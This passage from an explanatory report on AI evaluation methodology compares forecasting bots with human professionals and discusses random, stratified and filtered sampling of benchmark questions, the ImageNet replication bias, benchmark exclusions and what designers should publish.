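The questions that resolved between April and August were harder for the market, so the average difficulty rose by 37%. ForecastBench adds the same average to everyone's score, which doesn't affect the ranking on any given day but means that indexes from different dates aren't comparable. Cassi's index was 76.6 in August, and the superforecasters' was 80.3 in April. With April's average difficulty, the same performance would have earned Cassi about 81.5.

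The change also makes gaps look smaller. The superforecasters' lead over the newer market price shrank from 4.0 index points to 3.3, even though the difference in Brier scores stayed the same. The score relative to the market is therefore better for tracking a forecaster over time.

### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus avoids most of these problems by giving the same questions to its bots and to a team of ten professional forecasters, known as Pros. In spring 2026, it drew the Pros' questions at random from those it was about to give the bots, with some limits to spread out the dates. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. The comparison covers the 99 questions that both groups answered and Metaculus could score, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

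Metaculus chose the ten bots for the AI team by their results on the tournament questions that the Pros hadn't answered. If it had picked the bots that did best on the questions both groups answered, the AI team would have included some that were merely lucky.

The head-to-head score on a question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pro team gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

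| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6 |

If the Pros gave the eventual outcome a 60% chance, a score of −20 would mean the bots gave it 49%, and a score of −1.25 would mean they gave it 59.3%. When Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead in July 2026, the latest published comparison was from the second quarter of 2025. The spring results came out in September and showed that most of the lead had disappeared.

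The summer figures are from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December. The confidence interval is a rough calculation from the reported p-value of 0.935. The average is closer to zero than in spring, but the estimate is less precise, so it is no stronger evidence that the two teams are equal. The results from both seasons make it unlikely that the Pros still lead by nearly as much as they did in 2025.

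Pros still do better when Metaculus ranks people and bots individually. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. In summer, only four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

Even on shared questions, the individual ranking depends partly on which questions each forecaster skipped, because it uses total points, as other Metaculus tournament rankings do. In spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut came 15th after answering 71 of the 99 questions. Its average score was 23.2, higher than those of six of the ten Pros. Ranking by average would have put it fifth, but the 71 questions may have suited it, and the confidence interval for its average ran from 11 to 35. Skipped questions affect the comparison between teams less, because a team still has a forecast when one member misses a question.

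The questions in these tests usually resolve within a few months, so the results can't show who is better at forecasting several years ahead. The Pros are also a different group from the superforecasters in ForecastBench, though they had some of the advantages that Good Judgment thought were missing there. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts.

### The standing in late 2026

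The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, has also become close. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer contest still running, a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten spots. De Neufville works with Preseen. Each contest has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins.

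In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions. The Metaculus team results support rough equality on short-term questions, with a margin of several points either way, but don't yet support the claim that AI is better. Pros still took the top four individual places in the summer comparison.

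ForecastBench could soon provide a more direct answer about superforecasters. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with them in autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment expects that a round run like the last one would also go out of date, because AI systems would keep improving after the human forecasts were collected. It would prefer a continuing contest in which both sides can update their forecasts.

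## How should a question set be drawn and reported?

Metaculus drew the shared questions for its two teams at random, but few AI benchmarks choose questions this way. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their questions. Only 7.0% used random sampling alone, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain.

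Questions chosen for convenience can differ from the intended ones in ways that affect the score. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that students take without calculators. It uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers.

### From a claim to a list

A designer first has to decide which questions the score is meant to cover and list them, because a random draw represents only what is on the list. ForecastBench, for example, draws from a bank that held 6,435 questions when Karger and colleagues described it. They added market questions only if people were actively trading on them, because those tend to be of higher quality. Even a careful sample from the bank therefore provides no evidence about thinly traded questions.

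Nobody can write a complete list of questions about a target such as "world events". The designer can instead choose a narrower population, such as every question that five named sites opened in March, and limit the claim to that population, although this makes the claim less impressive.

### Drawing the questions

A simple random sample can include very few questions of a rare kind. Stratified sampling avoids this by sorting the list into groups (strata) and drawing at random within each. In *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026), a method for testing AI products, experts choose the characteristics most likely to affect performance. The testers then use past data to find each group's real share of the population.

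Suppose a list contains 9,000 routine questions and 1,000 hard ones, and a model would get 90% of the routine ones and 40% of the hard ones right. The designer draws 100 of each. The plain average is about 65%, but routine questions make up nine-tenths of the list, so the correct estimate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%. Its margin of error is about 5.4 percentage points, slightly worse than the 4.9 points from a simple random sample of 200. But the margin for hard questions alone falls from about 21 points to 10, because the designer draws 100 of them instead of the 20 or so that a simple random sample would include.

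*EvalResearchBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build their own evaluations, includes a comparison set of this kind. Its maintainers screened 21,083 eligible tasks from 16 sources and set a quota for each source, such as eight tasks from each of five coding tests. A random number generator then picked the tasks within each source, without using any model's scores. Every task counts equally in the averages, so they reflect the quotas rather than each source's share of the 21,083 eligible tasks.

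Testing a single model on the benchmark suite HELM can cost $9,337, according to *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026). To reduce this cost, researchers have developed methods that use earlier models' answers to pick a small, informative subset of questions and predict the full score from it. Kawano and colleagues cite a study by Guanhua Zhang and others, which found that none of these methods consistently beat the average of a random subset when the new model was more accurate than the earlier ones. A leading model is usually more accurate than earlier models when it is released.

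*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) finds that random subsets often do well but can be unstable, because one draw may be much better than another. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) concludes that telling similar models apart takes a larger subset, and that random sampling is often good enough at that size.

Kawano and colleagues also illustrate Meng's point, from the first section, that a larger sample doesn't fix a skewed draw. They used a data set in which people had rated every chatbot response they received, so the true average was known. They then drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear as others. The error in the average persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

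When the sample covered 5% of the data, the correlation between a response's rating and whether it was in the sample was only about 0.029. By Meng's formula, that correlation shifts the sample average by 0.029 × √(0.95/0.05), or about 0.13 standard deviations.

### Before anyone knows the answers

The designer of a forecasting question set also has to fix it before the outcomes are known. Bosse and colleagues generated all their questions between 27 September and 2 October 2025, with resolution dates from 15 October to the end of the year. They had to wait until January to settle the answers.

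Settling the questions also takes work. An expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI, so settling all 1,499 would take about 325 hours. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents do it instead and asked the expert to check a random 100. The expert found four mistakes and also judged that three of the 100 questions should be cancelled, mostly because their wording required a source that didn't publish the necessary data. Designers should write the rules for cancelling questions in advance, since otherwise they could cancel those that a favoured forecaster did badly on.

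Random sampling can't undo an earlier selection by outcome. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* drew 20 questions at random from each of ForecastBench's data sources, but only from questions that had already resolved. For market questions, it chose two rounds partly because many of their questions had resolved, then used all the resolved ones, roughly 100 of about 250 in each round. Using only resolved questions matters little for the data questions, because they have fixed resolution dates, but the market questions could include too many that resolved early because something happened.

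### When the test has to be hard

A purely random set may contain too few questions that distinguish between the best models. Designers who instead filter questions with a panel of models can reduce the unfairness that filtering introduces in several ways, but none removes it completely.

| Remedy | What it corrects | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Score new runs, not the answers used for filtering | Bad luck on the filtering run | Panel members' lasting weaknesses |
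| Use a larger panel | Much of the penalty for a model's own vote | The disadvantage of having many relatives on the panel |
| Use a more varied panel | The disadvantage for one heavily represented family | Any weakness that most of the panel shares |
| Choose questions with one group of models and score another | The effect of a model's own answers | The effect of related models' answers |
| Score a random unfiltered sample as well | Misleading claims about ordinary questions | The hard set's own bias |

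The first three require little more than computing time. The fourth excludes the models used to choose the questions from the main ranking, which is awkward if people most want to compare those models.

Unlike the other remedies, the unfiltered sample is meant to estimate accuracy on the original candidate questions, without distortion from the filter. Most of its questions will be too easy to rank the leading models. For Humanity's Last Exam, the random sample of all attempts suggested earlier would also show how much of GPT-4o's low score was due to the filter. The main extra work would be having experts check the added questions.

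Testing a benchmark on models whose results were not used to build it can reveal serious ranking errors. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EVALBUILDER*, asked AI agents to write short, cheap tests that would rank models in the same order as an expensive coding benchmark. The agents could see the results of seven models while they worked, but not those of three others. One agent's test put 14 of 20 pairs of visible models in the right order, but only 3 of 22 pairs that included a hidden model, where guessing would have got about 11 right.

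This was the worst of ten attempts. In five of them, accuracy was higher on the pairs with hidden models. The agents wrote new questions instead of filtering old ones, so these results don't show how often ordinary filtering fails in this way.

### Choosing with one half, scoring the other

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, separated the models that chose the questions from the models being ranked. They wanted to know whether small leads would survive a different but reasonable choice of questions. They used archived answers to five benchmarks and proceeded as follows:

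1. They divided the people and companies that had released the models into two halves.
2. Using one half's models, they estimated how much each question favoured some model families, such as Qwen or Llama, over others of similar ability.
3. Among questions of similar topic and difficulty, they kept the half with the least favouritism. They weighted these so that each topic and difficulty level counted as much as before.
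4. They scored the other half's models on the chosen questions, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

For comparison, they also drew 1,000 random sets with the same size and mix of questions.

The overall rankings barely changed. Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when every pair of models stays in the same order and −1 when every pair swaps, was between 0.900 and 0.948. But many models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other changed places.

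| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on the chosen questions | Typically reversed on random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the original order of two near-tied models predicted their order on the chosen questions only slightly better than a coin flip. On WinoGrande, near-tied models switched order no more often on the chosen questions than on random sets, but a third of them switched even on random sets.

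A model's own answers can't explain these reversals, because they had no influence on the questions used to score it. Li points out that answers from related models might still have contributed. For example, two versions of Llama released by different companies could end up in different halves.

Zheng and Yang's results mean that a lead of less than one point is weak evidence that a model is better, even on a test with thousands of questions. They don't show which order is correct, because no family gained consistently across the benchmarks, and questions that favour one family may test a skill it really has.

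### Rebuilding a test: the case of ImageNet

Designers sometimes need to replace a test because developers have used it for so long that their models may suit its particular questions. To make the new test as difficult as the old one, designers match the two sets of questions on some measure of difficulty. If that measure is noisy, the matching itself introduces bias.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues faced this problem when they rebuilt ImageNet's photo-recognition test for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected new photos from Flickr, the image-sharing site used for the original test, and had at least ten paid annotators judge whether each photo showed the labelled object. The share who said yes, called the selection frequency, roughly measures how easy a photo is. The researchers then chose 10,000 photos whose selection frequencies matched those of the original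 test.

Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photos, but their ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues doubted that overuse of the old test caused the drop, because newer models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, even though there had been more opportunity to tune them to that test. They suspected that the new photos were harder, and drew two more test sets from the same candidates to show how much difficulty could affect scores.

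| How they chose the photos | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Any photo with a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten with the highest frequency for each object | 93% | +2.1 points |

Recht and colleagues removed wrongly labelled photos from all three sets, but average accuracy still differed by about 14 points between the hardest and easiest sets.

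The matched photos had about the same average selection frequency as the originals (73% compared with 71%) but were still much harder for the classifiers. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) attributed most of the drop in accuracy to noise in the matching. They compared it to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips each fair coin ten times, about one in a thousand will land heads every time. Those coins match the rigged ones in those flips, but they will average five heads in the next ten.

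The same thing happens with photos. The original designers had kept only photos that most annotators accepted, while the new candidates included many unclear ones. An unclear photo that eight of its ten annotators accepted by chance could therefore match a clear photo that eight had also accepted.

Engstrom and colleagues worked out the size of the effect in a simplified model. If n annotators judge each photo, the new test is a mixture in which a share

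n / (n + α + β)

of the photos has the intended difficulty and the rest are like the unfiltered candidates. Here α and β are numbers that describe how selection frequencies vary among the candidates. If both are 2, ten annotators give a test in which 10/14, or 71%, of the photos are as intended. With 40 annotators, the share rises to 91%, but no finite number brings it to 100%.

They then had 40 new annotators judge each photo. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photos and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new photos were less clear. After they corrected for this, 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

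Anyone who matches language-model questions by how often a few models solve them can make the same mistake. If the new candidates are mostly easy, some will look hard because the models had an unlucky run, and the rebuilt test will be easier than the old one. Designers should measure the difficulty of the chosen questions again, using runs or ratings that were not used to choose them. Recht and colleagues could have found the problem this way with their own data. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five annotators' ratings and checked the result against the other annotators' ratings. They found that the first five had overestimated the selection frequency by 2 to 3 points.

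### How much would the missing questions have to matter?

Users of an existing benchmark can't redraw it, but they can sometimes work out whether the excluded questions could reverse a result. If W is the share of the target population that the designers excluded, then for any score that averages over questions,

lead on all questions = (1 − W) × lead on kept questions + W × lead on excluded questions.

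Suppose model A leads model B by 4 points on a benchmark that excludes 60% of the question population. The included questions contribute 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points to A's overall lead, so B is better overall if A trails by more than 1.6/0.6 = 2.67 points on the excluded questions. That threshold would be 16 points if the benchmark excluded 20% of the population, and 0.44 points if it excluded 90%.

A deficit of 2.67 points is unlikely if the designers dropped questions at random, but it could easily occur if they dropped everything that needs specialist knowledge and B is the stronger model on specialist topics. If more than half of the questions were excluded and nothing is known about them, no lead on the remaining questions can show which model is more accurate overall, because the excluded questions could outweigh even a 100-point lead.

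### An audit of ten benchmarks

The share excluded can be very large. Li examined ten widely used benchmarks for systems that recommend products, search for text, or predict missing links in a database. Benchmark designers in these fields apply a fixed rule, such as keeping only products with enough reviews.

Seven of the ten benchmarks excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they were supposed to evaluate, and six excluded more than half. Amazon-Book excluded the most, keeping only 0.03% of the possible pairs of customers and books. Li couldn't calculate a share for the other three because the original data weren't available. One of them comes from a 2013 copy of a database that nobody distributes any more.

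Five of the ten benchmarks had restrictions that their documentation didn't fully describe. For example, a benchmark for predicting citations tests a paper only if it has at least six references to other papers in the data. Li chose these benchmarks because researchers use them often, so the results don't show how common such exclusions are in other benchmarks. The percentages are also based on different units, such as papers or customer–product pairs, so they aren't suitable for ranking the benchmarks.

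Excluding a large share of the possible answers doesn't necessarily change the ranking. Li tested this on WN18RR, a benchmark built from WordNet, a database of relations between groups of synonyms. For each question, a model ranks possible answers, such as the broader categories a word might belong to. WN18RR leaves out about 63% of the possible answers, but Li could restore them because they are still in WordNet.

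Five models and a simple popularity rule made 15 pairs, and only one pair clearly changed order between the kept answers and the full set. The score was the average share of wrong answers ranked below the right one. The model DistMult led another, ConvE, by 0.0057 on the kept answers, but ConvE led by 0.0104 on the full set.

Even this one case is fragile. Li didn't adjust for having made 15 comparisons. When Li reweighted the excluded answers so that rare words counted no more than in the original benchmark, ConvE's lead disappeared. DistMult also stayed ahead on another common score, reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

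The formula above doesn't work for reciprocal rank when a benchmark leaves out possible answers instead of whole questions. Li gives an example with two questions in which model A averages 0.75 when the right answer is ranked against only the kept answers and 0.75 when it is ranked against only the excluded ones, while model B averages 0.67 on each. When all the answers are ranked together, A averages 0.50 and B averages 0.60. A ranks one wrong answer above the right one on both questions, but that wrong answer is a kept answer on one question and an excluded answer on the other, so each of A's separate averages reflects only one of the two mistakes. B ranks the right answer first overall on one question and fifth on the other.

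### What to publish

Li could check these exclusions only where the original data and a usable description were available. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks designers to explain and justify how they sampled their problems and, if they didn't sample at random, to discuss how this limits their conclusions. Li's recommendations are more specific. A benchmark's designers should publish:

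- the population they drew from and the unit they evaluate, such as a question or a customer
- a selection rule exact enough for somebody else to reproduce the set
- for a filter based on models, the panel's members and their families, the threshold and how it treats ties
- the panel's result on each question, including the questions that were dropped.

Anyone who reports a ranking should name the population and score it refers to, and say whether the panel included any of the ranked models or related models. They should also say whether the scored answers are the same ones used for filtering, because if they are, the direction of the bias is known.

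Reporting dropped questions takes little work if the designers keep records as they go, but the records may be impossible to reconstruct later, as with MMLU-Pro's two stages of removal. Future models may train on published questions, so designers may want to keep some of the dropped ones private.

### Test a sample of what was left out

An evaluator can test whether the excluded questions matter most directly by drawing some at random and having the models answer them. In the example with 60% excluded, A leads by 4 points on the kept questions, so it is better overall if it trails by less than 2.67 points on the rest. Suppose the evaluator draws 400 excluded questions, A does 3 points better on them, and exactly one of the two models is right on about 20% of them. The margin of error for the difference is then about 4.4 points, so A's lead on all the excluded questions is probably between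 −1.4 and 7.4 points. Since even the low end is above −2.67, the evaluator can conclude that A is better overall, by an estimated 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.4 points. With only 100 questions, the margin would be about 8.8 points, too wide to settle which model is better overall.

Each sampled question needs a reliable answer to score against, which rules out most questions the designers dropped as ambiguous. Some systems also can't answer the excluded questions without retraining. For instance, a recommendation system that identifies customers by number can't make predictions about customers it has never seen.

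Researchers have to sample forecasting questions before the outcomes are known, because people can't make an honest forecast afterward. If FutureSearch had set aside 200 of its clearly worded rejected questions at random in October 2025, and had the same models forecast them alongside the main set, an expert would have needed about 43 hours to settle the answers by hand.
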